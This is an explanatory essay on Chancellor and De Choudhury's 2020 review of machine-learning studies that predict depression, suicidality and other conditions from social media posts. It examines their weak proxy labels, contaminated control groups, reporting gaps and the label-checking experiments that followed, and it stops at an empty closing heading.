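# Chancellor and De Choudhury's 2020 Review of Predicting Mental Health from Social Media

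## The review and how it was carried out

*Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (2020) is a critical review of research that tries to predict, from what people post and do online, whether they have a mental disorder. Stevie Chancellor of Northwestern University and Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, both computer scientists, published it in npj Digital Medicine in March 2020. They read 75 papers from 2013 to 2018 and recorded how each paper's researchers decided who had the condition, what data they used, and how they built and tested their model. Their central criticism was that many of these researchers never showed that the people they counted as depressed, anxious or suicidal really were.

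Research on predicting mental health from social media began to grow quickly in 2013. By the time of the review, computer scientists had reported accuracies of 80 to 90% in predicting conditions such as depression, suicidality and schizophrenia, usually without a clinical interview. They hoped that such models could detect a developing illness early or help reach people who never see a clinician, and Facebook had already adopted a similar approach for suicide prevention. The papers covered symptoms and passing states as well as diagnoses, so Chancellor and De Choudhury used the term *mental health status* for both mental disorders and related matters such as suicidality, self-harm and stress.

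### From posts to a prediction

An early Twitter study from the review's corpus shows how such a model works. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) set out to predict major depressive disorder, which is what "depression" usually means in this literature, from tweets people wrote before the illness began. They paid 1,583 people 90 cents each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to fill in the CES-D. This screening questionnaire has 20 questions about the past week (how often the person felt lonely, had crying spells and so on) and is scored from 0 to 60. Participants also took a second depression questionnaire, so that the researchers could discard careless answers, and said whether and when they had been diagnosed with depression.

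Of these people, 637 agreed to share their Twitter accounts. The researchers removed unreliable respondents and anyone whose depression had not begun within a suitable period, which left 476 people. They used a CES-D score of 22 as the cut-off, which put 171 people in the depressed group and 305 in the other.

They then collected a year of tweets per person, about 2.2 million in all. The year ended at the reported onset of the illness for the depressed group and on the day of the survey for everyone else. The algorithm they chose, a support vector machine, takes numbers as input, so the researchers turned each person's feed into features, or measured properties of the data. They counted posts and replies, first-person pronouns, negative emotion words, names of antidepressants and terms from a depression vocabulary that they had built from Yahoo! Answers. An "insomnia index" compared the amount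 of posting at night with the amount by day. Each measure gave one value per day, and the researchers summarized each year-long series with four numbers: its mean, its variance, its entropy (roughly, its unpredictability) and its "momentum", the average gap between a day's value and the level before it. With age, gender, education and income added, they counted 188 features per person.

A support vector machine computes the boundary that best separates two groups, here the depressed and the non-depressed users. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the users, tested it on the remaining tenth, and rotated the split until every user had been tested. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The best version was about 70% accurate, while labeling everyone "not depressed" would have been 64% accurate. Of the users the model flagged as depressed, 74% belonged to the depressed group,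 and the model flagged 63% of that group.

### Labels and what they measure

All of those percentages depend on the questionnaire labels that produced the split into 171 and 305. Researchers call such labels the *ground truth*, meaning the answers they treat as correct when they train and test a model. The name can mislead, because an accuracy of 70% means that the model's output matched the questionnaire labels 70% of the time. It doesn't measure how often the output would match a psychiatrist's judgment.

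Questionnaires cost money and need willing participants, so many researchers infer the label from online behaviour instead. They might count a person as depressed for joining a depression forum or tweeting "I was diagnosed with depression". Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) explain in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* that these *proxy labels* are appealing because researchers can gather them cheaply and in bulk, without interacting with the people concerned.

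Chancellor and De Choudhury use the hashtag #depression as an example, asking whether it identifies people with major depressive disorder or some other group interested in the topic. Ernala and colleagues point out that the followers of mental health accounts include carers, clinicians and charities running awareness campaigns, who also have reasons to use the hashtag. Many people also say "depression" when they mean a bad week. Chancellor and De Choudhury think the hashtag may be a useful signal of mood or stress, but nobody had tested it as a stand-in for a diagnosis.

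They are asking about *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Good test scores cannot establish it. Suppose a researcher gathers a thousand people who post #depression and a thousand who do not, trains a model on most of them and tests it on the rest. The model might score very well by picking up the vocabulary of awareness campaigns. In this literature, *internal validity* means success on held-out cases from the same dataset (in experimental psychology, the term usually concerns whether a treatment caused an effect). *External validity* means success on people from another population or source, such as the patients of a clinic. A model can have high internal validity and almost no external validity, as Ernala and colleagues found when they took models trained on proxy labels for schizophrenia and tested them on diagnosed patients.

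The same doubts apply to the *control group*, the people who serve as examples of not having the condition. Many researchers draw random users for this group. In *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, a companion paper on the first 55 papers of the same corpus, Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019) object that a random group must contain some people with the disorder, because the general population does. De Choudhury and colleagues cite a yearly rate of major depressive episodes in North America of 8 to 10% among women and 3 to 5% among men. At those rates, a control group of a thousand random women would include 80 to 100 who had such an episode that year, and the model would learn to treat them all as healthy.

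A validated questionnaire is a much better basis for a label than a hashtag, but the 2013 labels still have problems. According to the researchers' description of their recruitment, all 476 people in the final set reported a diagnosis of depression with a recent onset. The 305 controls therefore seem to be people with a history of depression who scored low in one particular week, rather than people who had never been depressed. The labels and tweets also cover different periods. Participants took the CES-D, which asks about the past week, in September and October 2012, but the tweets from the depressed group stop at an onset between three months and about a year earlier. The researchers therefore used symptoms from autumn 2012 to identify who had been about to become ill months before.

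### Assembling the corpus

Reviewers in medicine can usually search a few large journal databases, but computer scientists publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the standard indexes cover badly. When Chancellor and De Choudhury tried Google Scholar, they got more than 200,000 candidates. They instead picked 41 English-language conferences and journals likely to carry this research, from general science journals to specialist meetings on language processing and human-computer interaction. They searched these for every pairing of 16 mental health terms (such as "suicide", "bipolar disorder" and "stress") with eight social media terms (such as "social network", "forum" and "twitter"). They searched the proceedings of one important workshop, CLPsych, by hand because no search engine indexed it properly.

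Chancellor and De Choudhury report that their search, run in May 2018, produced 4,420 matches. They removed duplicates and kept only original, peer-reviewed, archived studies from 2008 to 2017, which left 2,344. Most of these were unrelated to the subject, such as studies that concerned cancer or used hospital records. Screening titles and abstracts cut the set to 87, and reading those in full cut it to 44.

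At that last stage a paper had to meet four conditions:

- It had to address mental health in a clinically specific way, through a mood or psychosocial disorder, its symptoms or its severity. This ruled out studies of happiness or general mood, and also studies of autism and ADHD.
- It had to make quantitative predictions, whether by regression, machine learning or time series analysis.
- Its data had to come from social media. Search histories, text messages and fitness trackers did not count.
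- It had to make predictions about individuals.

Chancellor and De Choudhury applied the condition about individuals somewhat loosely. In 25 of the 75 papers, the model classified posts, and the researchers then applied the classification to the people who wrote them.

Chancellor and De Choudhury then searched the reference lists of the 44 papers. They report that these lists yielded 519 candidates, of which 11 qualified, bringing the total to 55, and that further rounds found little new. In September 2019 they repeated the procedure for 2018 and added 20 papers, for a final corpus of 75. They count only 16 papers from 2018 in that corpus, so about four of the 20 must be older papers that the first search missed. The corpus is a large sample of the field up to 2018, but probably not all of it. A paper in an obscure venue had little chance of being included if no paper in the corpus cited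 it.

Twitter supplied data for 30 of the 75 papers, Reddit and the Chinese platform Sina Weibo for 13 each, Facebook for six and Instagram for four. The search may have favoured Twitter slightly, since Twitter, Facebook and Instagram were the only networks among its keywords, but the other two still appeared in few papers. Fifty-four papers used data in English, 14 in Chinese and four in Japanese. Depression was the subject of 37 papers and suicidality of 22. Eating disorders, schizophrenia and anxiety had eight papers each, and stress had seven. These figures overlap because some papers covered several conditions. The review's conclusions about the field therefore rest largely on studies of depression and suicidality, and on English-language posts.

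### Reading the papers, and the limits of the method

To compare the papers, Chancellor and De Choudhury wrote a rubric of more than 100 items to record about each one, including how the researchers collected and cleaned their data, how they reported results, and whether they commented on their own design choices. The two authors tested the rubric on four randomly chosen papers and adjusted it. Chancellor then read and coded the entire corpus twice, each time in a random order, before both authors discussed the patterns that emerged.

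One person went through all 75 papers twice, which is careful work, but the review gives no measure of agreement between independent coders. This hardly matters for many items, such as whether a paper states how many people were in its dataset, because anyone can check them. It matters more for the review's main criticism, which depends on judgements such as whether a team has properly defined anxiety or reflected enough on its choice of labels. Two competent readers could differ on these, and a second reading by the same person would not reveal the difference. The update may also have missed part of the text, since one count in the results still gives 55 papers as its total.

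The larger limit is that Chancellor and De Choudhury worked only from published papers. They did not rerun any models or compare labels with clinical records, so they can show that researchers left out a detail or did not defend a label, but not that the label was wrong or that the result would not replicate. One team may have checked its labels thoroughly and written only one sentence about it, while another may have reported every detail of a model that would fail on new data. Finding out whether the labels and results hold up takes experiments like those Ernala and colleagues ran on schizophrenia.

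Chancellor and De Choudhury were also reviewing some of their own work. De Choudhury is an author of 13 of the 75 papers, and Chancellor is a co-author of three of those. In the companion paper, Chancellor and colleagues acknowledge that two of them had work in the corpus, which made them "critical insiders" and also objects of their own critique. People who have built these models know what shortcuts get taken, but the arrangement also meant that the only coder was assessing her own papers and her co-author's.

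There is little sign that De Choudhury went easy on her own papers. The review's examples of papers that take proxy labels at face value include a 2017 study of stress on college campuses that she wrote with Koustuv Saha. Its list of papers that never define anxiety includes a 2018 study she co-wrote. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), a survey of her own decade of research, she blames gaps in the validity of predictions of mental health from social media partly on "an over-reliance on behavioral proxies".

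The praise is harder to take at face value, because one of the few studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury recommend as models of strong construct validity is De Choudhury's own 2013 Twitter study. They recommend it because she and her colleagues defined major depressive disorder from the clinical literature and then assessed it with a questionnaire. Most of the field took neither step, but a reviewer with no stake in the paper might still have asked about those 305 controls.

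## What the review found and recommended

De Choudhury and colleagues were unusual in asking people about their symptoms. Researchers used a screening questionnaire in only 14 of the 75 papers. More often, they judged people's health from what they had written or which groups they had joined online. Chancellor and De Choudhury counted these sources of positive labels, meaning labels that mark a person or post as showing the condition:

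| Source of the label | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessment | 27 | Clinicians, researchers or paid online workers read posts and judge them |
| Community or network affiliation | 25 | Posting in a suicide crisis forum |
| Self-disclosure | 17 | Tweeting "I was diagnosed with PTSD" |
| Screening questionnaire | 14 | A high score on the CES-D |
| Keywords | 10 | Writing "ultimate goal weight", as a sign of an eating disorder |
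| Labels acquired from others | 9 | Reusing the labelled data from an earlier paper |
| News reports | 2 | Finding the accounts of people named in reports of suicides |
| Medical diagnostic codes | 1 | A code for depression in a patient's health record |

The counts add up to 105 because many teams used more than one method. In 33 papers the researchers took their first labels at face value, in 40 they combined two methods, and in two they combined three. (That would make 119 uses rather than 105, so Chancellor and De Choudhury may not have counted every follow-up check as a method.)

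The usual second step was for someone to read the posts. Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, searched for tweets such as "I was diagnosed with X", where X was one of four conditions, and read the matches to remove jokes and quotations. For PTSD, 477 users matched the search, and 244 remained after the researchers had read the tweets and dropped accounts with too few tweets or too little English. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledge that reading a tweet cannot confirm a diagnosis, but argue that stigma makes false claims unlikely. They also acknowledge that people who announce a diagnosis may differ from those who keep it private.

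News reports are a rare source that leaves little doubt about what happened to a person. In *Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Chinese Microblogs with Psychological Lexicons*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) identified 53 people who had posted suicide notes on Sina Weibo before their deaths. Their best model found about 60% of the posts labelled suicidal, and 79% of the posts it flagged had that label. A model trained on these 53 people's posts may still miss suicidal people who write nothing like a suicide note.

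### Control groups

The counts for control groups also overlap, so a team that drew random users and then matched them by age would count twice. The counts add up to 85. Researchers in 29 papers made some effort to confirm that the controls did not have the condition, for example through a low questionnaire score or an expert's reading of their posts. Teams drew random users or posts in 23 papers, and chose people who had not disclosed a condition or joined a mental health community in 22. Eight teams matched controls to the positive group on traits such as age, gender or activity, and three took control data from elsewhere.

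Choosing controls who have disclosed nothing has the same flaw as drawing them at random, because people can be depressed without saying so or having a diagnosis. Coppersmith and colleagues used 5,728 random Twitter users as controls and warned that hundreds of them probably had one of the four conditions they studied. At the North American rates that De Choudhury and colleagues cite, roughly 315 to 430 of these controls would have had a major depressive episode within a year, assuming equal numbers of men and women. The controls may therefore have included nearly as many depressed people as the group labelled as depressed, which had 441 members.

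Depressed users would have made up only 5 to 8% of the control group, so a model could still find real differences between the groups. But their presence makes the model's errors harder to interpret. When Coppersmith and colleagues' model was set to flag 10% of the controls, it caught 48% of the users who had disclosed depression. Every flagged control counted as a false alarm, although some were probably depressed.

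### From a weak label to a clinical claim

Chancellor and De Choudhury trace poor construct validity to how studies define the condition. "Anxiety" can mean a group of disorders, a symptom of another disorder, a passing emotion or, in everyday speech, a personality trait. They found that none of the studies of anxiety defined the term specifically enough to measure it. Researchers who studied depression rarely said they meant major depressive disorder. A team that has not decided which meaning of a term it is studying cannot say what a correct label would be.

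The next gap is between the definition and the label. Chancellor and De Choudhury report that no team reflected on which labelling method suited its condition, or on how many methods it would need to combine. That is too sweeping, since Coppersmith and colleagues listed the weaknesses of their labels and offered some evidence for them. The language of their diagnosed users differed from that of the controls in some of the ways that earlier studies of depression had found. This evidence is only indirect, and many teams offered none. The criticism also applies to questionnaires. A CES-D score is a tested measure of symptoms, but researchers who used one did not establish how strongly it relates to what they measured on social media.

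Training then carries any fault in the labels into the model. The researchers explained their choice of algorithm in 41 papers, and in 30 of those they chose it because it performed best, meaning it matched the labels most closely. If the labels mark membership of a forum, this procedure selects the algorithm that best recognizes forum members.

In *Detecting anxiety on Reddit*, one of the studies in the corpus, Shen and Rudzicz (2017) defined anxiety disorders in their introduction as conditions marked by excessive fear and worry about future threats, but they did not connect this definition to their labels. They collected 9,971 posts from four Reddit forums about anxiety and 12,837 control posts from forums on topics such as jokes, personal finance and working in a call centre. A post from the anxiety forums by someone nervous about an exam would get the same label as a post by someone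 with a disorder.

Shen and Rudzicz's best models were 98% accurate. "Anxiety" was the top frequent word distinguishing the anxiety posts, while "phone" and "customer" were among those that marked the controls. The models had therefore learned to tell posts about anxiety from posts about other things, which is much easier than telling people with an anxiety disorder from people without one. Shen and Rudzicz often describe the task accurately, as detecting "anxiety-related posts", but they justify it by citing the shortage of mental health professionals and an "urgent need" for detection tools that can serve large populations.

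Chancellor and De Choudhury worry most about the step from matching labels to helping patients. Researchers begin many of the 75 papers by saying they hope to assist diagnosis or treatment, but clinicians have little reason to trust a measure that nobody has tied to a diagnosis. Researchers also seldom reported the statistics that clinicians use, such as positive predictive value (the share of people flagged by a model who actually have the condition), and did little to check whom their data represented. In 53 papers they filtered the data, most often by dropping inactive accounts, but Chancellor and De Choudhury noticed only two papers in which researchers removed spam or advertisements, and none in which they removed bots or celebrities.

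### Five facts needed to rebuild a model

Chancellor and De Choudhury also checked whether each team had reported five facts that they consider the minimum for reproducing a predictive model.

| Fact | Papers reporting it | Papers omitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples or data points | 71 | 4 |
| Number of features | 42 | 33 |
| Algorithm or type of regression | 73 | 2 |
| Validation method | 72 | 3 |
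| Performance | 70 | 5 |

By Chancellor and De Choudhury's count, only 32 of the 75 papers (43%) included all five facts, while 67 included at least four. Missing feature counts make up 33 of the 47 omissions in the table. If the list had left out the number of features, at least 61 papers (81%) would have included everything on it, because the other 14 omissions can affect at most 14 papers.

These totals do not agree, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. If 32 papers had all five facts and 67 had at least four, then 35 papers lacked one fact and eight lacked two or more. That makes at least 51 omissions, but the counts for the five facts add up to only 47. Those counts alone allow anywhere from 28 to 42 complete papers, so the finding that fewer than half were complete is less certain than it looks. The number of features would still be the fact most often missing.

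Some researchers did not report how many features their models used. Where they did, the number ranged from seven to more than 15,000. With thousands of features and a few hundred people, a model can easily fit accidental patterns in its training data, and readers cannot judge that risk without knowing the number of features. The researchers who omitted it often named the kinds of features they had used, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), without saying how many numbers went into the model.

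The 43% figure is not the share of results that another team could reproduce. A paper that omits its feature count may be easy to reproduce if the researchers published their code. Even reporting all five facts may leave a paper impossible to reproduce, since a team that knows De Choudhury and colleagues used 188 features still lacks their tweets and depression vocabulary. A successful reproduction also wouldn't establish what a model measures. Another team could gather posts from the same Reddit forums as Shen and Rudzicz, reach 98% accuracy again and still not know whether anyone who wrote them had an anxiety disorder.

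### The proposed standards

Chancellor and De Choudhury recommend that researchers report 12 things, which fall into three groups:

- **Data and labels:** how they validated the ground truth for all the data, where the data came from, how many data points there were, and how they sampled the data and reduced bias.
- **Features:** where every feature came from, how many there were, and how the researchers reduced that number.
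- **Model and results:** which algorithm performed best, how they tuned its hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust), which validation metrics they used, how well the model performed, and what errors it made and why.

Only the item on ground truth deals directly with construct validity. Two others can help, because an account of the sampling shows who is missing from the data and an analysis of errors might reveal that a model depends on the word "anxiety". The other nine make a study easier to check or repeat, whatever it measures. Even the ground truth item only requires reporting. A team could satisfy it by stating that it had treated forum posts as cases of depression and checked none of them. That disclosure would help readers see how weak the labels were, but it wouldn't improve them.

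Chancellor and De Choudhury give their advice on improving the labels outside the list. They want researchers to start from the clinical literature and define the condition before looking for signs of it online. They also want researchers to work with psychiatrists, social workers and other experts, who could help translate a clinical term into something observable on social media.

Finally, Chancellor and De Choudhury suggest borrowing stronger study designs from other fields, including experiments, controlled studies and randomized trials. They do not explain what a randomized trial would test. It could show whether patients do better when their clinicians see a model's predictions, but researchers would have to compare the labels with clinical assessments of the same people to find out whether the labels are right.

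### The papers held up as models

Besides De Choudhury's own Twitter study, Chancellor and De Choudhury single out two papers for strong construct validity. One of them, *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018), took its labels from hospital records. Over 26 months, the researchers approached 11,224 patients in an emergency department, and 2,903 agreed to share their records and social media data. Many of these could not log in to Facebook or had posted too little. Of the rest, 114 had a depression code in their records and at least 500 words of Facebook posts from before the code first appeared.

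For each of these patients, the researchers randomly chose five others without the diagnosis and used their posts up to the same date. About one person in six in the sample was therefore depressed, which they took to be close to the rate in the wider population. They excluded from the controls 40 patients with related diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder or PTSD, and 36 who had prescriptions for antidepressants but no depression code.

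The model reached an AUC of 0.69, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Among the 307 patients who had posted regularly enough, using only posts from the six months before the diagnosis raised the AUC to 0.72. These results are modest but more informative than the 98% from Reddit, because Eichstaedt and colleagues' labels came from outside Facebook, and their model could not succeed just by recognizing which forum a post came from.

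Medical codes also have weaknesses. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that a depression code may record only what a patient said about a past illness, without any clinical assessment. They also note that doctors often miss depression, so some of the controls probably had undiagnosed depression. Their claim that the model does about as well as screening questionnaires has even weaker support, because the questionnaire results came from a separate study of 1,551 elderly adults, while their own patients averaged 30 years old.

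In the other paper, *Machine Classification and Analysis of Suicide-Related Communication on Twitter*, Burnap, Colombo and Scourfield aimed to classify tweets rather than diagnose people. They gathered posts from suicide-related websites and Tumblr, extracted the phrases typical of suicidal ones, and had two experienced suicide researchers cut the list to 62. They used these phrases to collect more than four million tweets over six weeks. Burnap and colleagues then worked with other suicide researchers to define six categories, including possible suicidal intent, flippant remarks, campaigning and condolences, plus a seventh for everything else. At least four paid online workers read each tweet in a sample of 1,000, and Burnap's team kept the 816 on which at least three quarters of the readers agreed.

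Only 13% of those tweets showed possible suicidal intent, while 30% were flippant. Yet four fifths of the original sample came from searches for phrases such as "kill myself", which experts had approved as signs of possible intent. A team that used these phrases as labels, without reading the tweets, would have counted many jokes and exaggerations as suicidal. Burnap and colleagues' categories are well suited to claims about what tweets express but give less support to claims about who is in danger, because nobody contacted the people who wrote the tweets and the labels reflect only how strangers read them.

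### Slips in the review

Most of the review's other errors don't affect its argument about labels. Chancellor and De Choudhury announce six methods of positive labelling but list eight. In their count of papers that combined two methods, the leftover total of 55 should be 75. They say that five studies examined anxiety but cite eight. Three of these date from 2018, so "five" is probably left over from before they updated the corpus. They also say that Eichstaedt and colleagues used codes from the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases and asked for consent afterwards, but the study used codes from the ninth edition and obtained consent first.

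Chancellor and De Choudhury make a more surprising mistake when they state that no paper used causal or "pseudo-causal" methods. Their corpus includes *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media* (2016), by De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues, which used propensity score matching, as De Choudhury describes in her 2025 survey. This method compares people who had a similar estimated chance of some exposure, given what is known about their past, so that known differences in their pasts are less likely to explain the outcome. The team used it to study which features of people's language on Reddit preceded a shift to suicidal thoughts.

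Elsewhere in the review, Chancellor and De Choudhury say more accurately that the use of causal methods was "very limited". The exception doesn't weaken their main criticism, because matching doesn't change the labels, and the 2016 team inferred that people had suicidal thoughts because they posted in a suicide crisis forum.

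## Experiments that check the labels

Chancellor and De Choudhury supported their criticism of proxy labels with an experiment that Ernala, De Choudhury and colleagues had published a year earlier. The team trained models on three proxy labels for schizophrenia, then tested them on people whom clinicians had assessed.

### Twitter labels and clinic patients

All three proxies came from Twitter in 2014. The simplest labelled everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organization's account as having the illness, which gave 861 people. Another used the 412 people who had tweeted about their own diagnosis, after the researchers removed false matches by hand. For the most careful proxy, two psychiatrists read each of these tweets with the ten posts before it and the ten after, and kept the 153 people whose statements they judged genuine. The controls were random Twitter users whose posts did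 not mention schizophrenia and who had posted about as much and had about as many followers as the labelled group.

The clinical sample had 88 patients, diagnosed through structured interviews, and 55 healthy volunteers whom researchers had already screened for psychiatric disorders. They all donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. Ernala's team set aside 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers for testing and trained a fourth model on the rest. All four models used common words and phrases and counts of psychological word categories, such as words about anger or the body.

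| Training label | AUC on users with the same kind of label | AUC on the clinical test set | Patients flagged (of 20) | Controls flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-report checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

An AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing. Given a random patient and a random control from the test set, the model would score the control higher about four times in five. Reversing its output would have produced an AUC of 0.80. A model trained on random labels would usually end up near 0.5, but this one had learned a real difference between groups of people, and that difference was reversed among the clinic's patients and controls.

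The words that most influenced the predictions suggest what the difference was. The model trained on followers of the support account heavily weighted "mental health", "illness" and "help", which rarely appeared in the patients' posts. It also treated swearing as a sign of health, and one of the patients it missed swore a lot. One healthy volunteer was flagged after joking about being mentally ill. Even the model trained on psychiatrist-checked statements missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

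The test set had only 29 people, so the scores are uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0 to 0.4 for the AUC of 0.20, and 0.28 to 0.74 for the AUC of 0.51. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the failure of the support-account label, but it could easily explain the apparent benefit of having psychiatrists check the self-reports, a rise from 0.38 to 0.51.

A bigger problem is that the platform changed along with the labels. The proxy models were trained on Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts in the clinical sample came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues had only 38 of its Twitter archives and thought these too few to model separately, so they combined them with the Facebook archives. To justify this, they turned the text from each platform into a vector (a list of numbers representing the words) and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two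 vectors point the same way. It was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the controls, and they concluded that the two sources were "linguistically equivalent".

Their later results undermine this defence. They used a similar calculation to show how far each proxy dataset was from the patients' posts. The dataset from the support account's followers scored 0.907, which they took as a sign of a mismatch, although they had accepted 0.84 as equivalence. The self-reports scored 0.980 and the model trained on them still failed, so a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that a model will work on new text.

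The mix of platforms also differed between patients and controls. Of the 88 patients, 73 gave Facebook data, compared with 32 of the 55 controls. In the clinical sample, classifying every Facebook user as a patient would give an AUC of 0.62, and the opposite rule would give 0.38. A model could therefore score above or below chance on this sample partly because of platform differences, which might have helped the model trained on patients and hurt the others.

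The patient model also had the advantage of being tested on cases from the same recruitment effort as its training cases. Its 0.82 therefore measures internal validity, and is comparable with the 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85 that the proxy models scored on their own kind of data. Nobody tested it on patients from another clinic. Ernala and colleagues showed that three Twitter models were useless for these patients. The word weights make the labels a likely cause, but the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the labels and how much from the move to Facebook.

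### How much a change of platform costs

Other studies suggest that the platform strongly affects how well a model predicts. In *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (2019), a model built on Facebook data predicted depression with a correlation of 0.32. When the researchers applied it to Twitter users who had filled in a survey, the correlation with their depression scores was 0.12. They attributed the drop to differences in vocabulary and subject matter between the two sites.

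Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on data from several platforms and tested them on others. They found a "substantial loss" in performance when a model moved between platforms. They also found confounding factors, meaning differences between the groups other than depression itself, that could lead researchers to overestimate how well their models work. These results make it more plausible that the change of platform explains part of the failure on schizophrenia patients. That failure is a problem for clinical use whether it comes from the platform or from bad labels.

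### Diagnoses that age

A self-reported diagnosis may be true when someone posts it but out of date a few years later. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) returned to a widely used Twitter dataset from the 2015 CLPsych workshop, in which 477 people had disclosed a depression diagnosis. They extended the data to 2021 by collecting later tweets from these people and their controls. They recovered 444 of the depression group but only 172 of the 872 controls, for reasons they could not fully explain.

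They divided the tweets into three periods of three years, trained a simple word-based classifier on each, and tested every classifier on every period. They used 250 random posts per person and different people for training and testing. Classifiers trained and tested on the same period had AUCs of 0.71 for 2012–2015, 0.66 for 2015–2018 and 0.68 for 2018–2021. The classifier trained on the oldest tweets scored 0.69 on the newest, so by this measure the age of the labels made very little difference.

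Reading the tweets gave a different result. For a sample of 300 people, one of the researchers read up to 30 tweets per person from a given period, picking the ones that most raised the classifier's estimate of depression. He judged them against the diagnostic criteria in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. In the depression group, 76% of people showed some evidence of depression in the first period, 45% in the second and 39% in the third. Two other annotators who checked part of the sample agreed with him only moderately.

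If the evidence of depression had nearly halved, the classifier should have done much worse. Harrigian and Dredze offer two explanations. The reader may have missed signs of depression outside the 30 tweets, or the classifier may have depended on lasting traits of people who announce a diagnosis. People in the depression group often argued with other users and wrote openly about sex, drugs and family conflict. An unexpected number ran fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the researchers had to filter out such tweets before training the classifiers. People can keep oversharing after an episode of depression ends, and a model that detects oversharing will keep matching the old labels when they are no longer true.

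The researchers also defend such labels, pointing out that most people in the depression group showed clear signs of depression around the time of the original disclosure, and that many of these signs stayed stable over time. They caution that one Twitter dataset isn't enough to establish whether self-disclosed diagnoses are valid in general. But the 76% is weaker support than it looks, because the reader counted any explicit mention of a diagnosis as strong evidence, and everyone in the group had been chosen for mentioning one. Some of the later decline may also be due to the original announcement falling in the first period.

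They also found depression among the controls. Of the 83 controls they examined from the first period, three (about 4%) showed strong evidence of it and another twelve showed some. That 4% is close to the 5 to 8% expected among random users.

If models learn how people talk after a diagnosis, one remedy is to train them only on posts written before it. *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data* tests this on users labelled by an outside survey. Training on the earlier posts improved the results, which fits the suspicion that models trained on ordinary data learn to recognize open discussion of mental health.

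### One group of users, two sets of labels

The best way to isolate the effect of a label is to change the label while keeping the people and the platform the same. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, did this with 1,006 Twitter users, nearly all recruited through a site for paid online work. The participants completed nine questionnaires, on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, and gave the researchers access to their accounts.

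The work by Kelley's team responds in part to Chancellor and De Choudhury's review. When they describe how common it is to identify cases from statements such as "I have PTSD", they cite a "recent review", which their reference list shows is this one. They also take from it the estimate that about 40% of studies use Twitter and 8% use Facebook, which matches the review's counts of 30 and six papers out of 75.

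The researchers used a standard dictionary to count words in categories such as negative emotion and focus on the present in a year of each person's tweets, retweets and likes. They trained a model on 70% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It explained 2.5% of the variance in depression scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.16. A model using only age and gender explained 3.9%, and adding the language data raised this to 4.5%.

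The model predicted depression no better than it predicted several other conditions. Without retraining, it explained 4.1% of the variance in generalized anxiety, 3.5% in schizotypy (traits that resemble mild symptoms of psychosis) and 2.5% in social anxiety. It weakly predicted eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and apathy, and did not predict alcohol abuse or impulsivity. People who score high on one of these questionnaires tend to score high on others, so a model trained on depression scores may learn a general sign of distress. Many models in the review's corpus probably do the same, but a team that compares depressed people only with healthy controls will not notice.

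Next, Kelley and colleagues divided the participants into depressed and not depressed, using the questionnaire's established cut-off. A classifier trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.57. They then relabelled the same people, counting anyone who had posted a word beginning with "depress" during the year as depressed. They removed the days on which such a word appeared, so that the classifier could not rely on it, and retrained the classifier. The AUC rose to 0.83.

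The keyword label was much easier to predict, but it was a poor indicator of depression, since only half of the people it picked out reached the questionnaire's cut-off. The rest had written about depression without reporting many symptoms. The classifier could identify the group even with the relevant days removed, so their other posts evidently resembled those of people who wrote about their symptoms and did have them. Some of the improvement may have come from detecting heavy Twitter users, who are more likely to use any given word at least once.

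The 2.5% estimate may understate what social media can reveal, because a dictionary ignores context and many participants had written little. Among the quarter who tweeted most, the model explained about 4%. In 2013, De Choudhury and colleagues had around 4,500 posts per person and reported an accuracy of about 70%, while Kelley's team reached at most 59% on a group of the same size with about half as many posts each. Eichstaedt and colleagues also did better, with an AUC of 0.69 on Facebook using labels from medical records.

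### What a flag would mean

The positive predictive value of such a model depends on how common depression is among the people screened. Suppose that a service screens 1,000 users and that 10% of them, or 100 people, are depressed. Kelley's classifier caught 52% of the depressed participants and correctly cleared 63% of the others, in a test on the 476 participants who had written the most. At those rates:

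- It would flag 52 of the 100 depressed users and miss 48.
- It would clear 567 of the 900 other users and flag 333 by mistake.

The service would flag 385 users, of whom 52 would be depressed. The positive predictive value would be 52/385, or about 14%. Choosing users at random would give 10%.

The same classifier looked much better in the study itself because roughly 45% of the participants scored above the cut-off. The published figures imply that a little over half of the participants it flagged were depressed. At a prevalence of 10%, it would have to correctly identify about 94% of the non-depressed users, up from 63%, for half of its flags to be correct.

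The keyword version, which counted people as depressed if they had posted a word beginning with "depress", shows how a weak label can make a screening tool look useful. It caught 77% of those people and cleared 89% of the others. In the same example, those rates give a positive predictive value of about 43%. But that is only the share of flagged users who have posted such a word, which can be checked without a screening tool.

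### Language models and private messages

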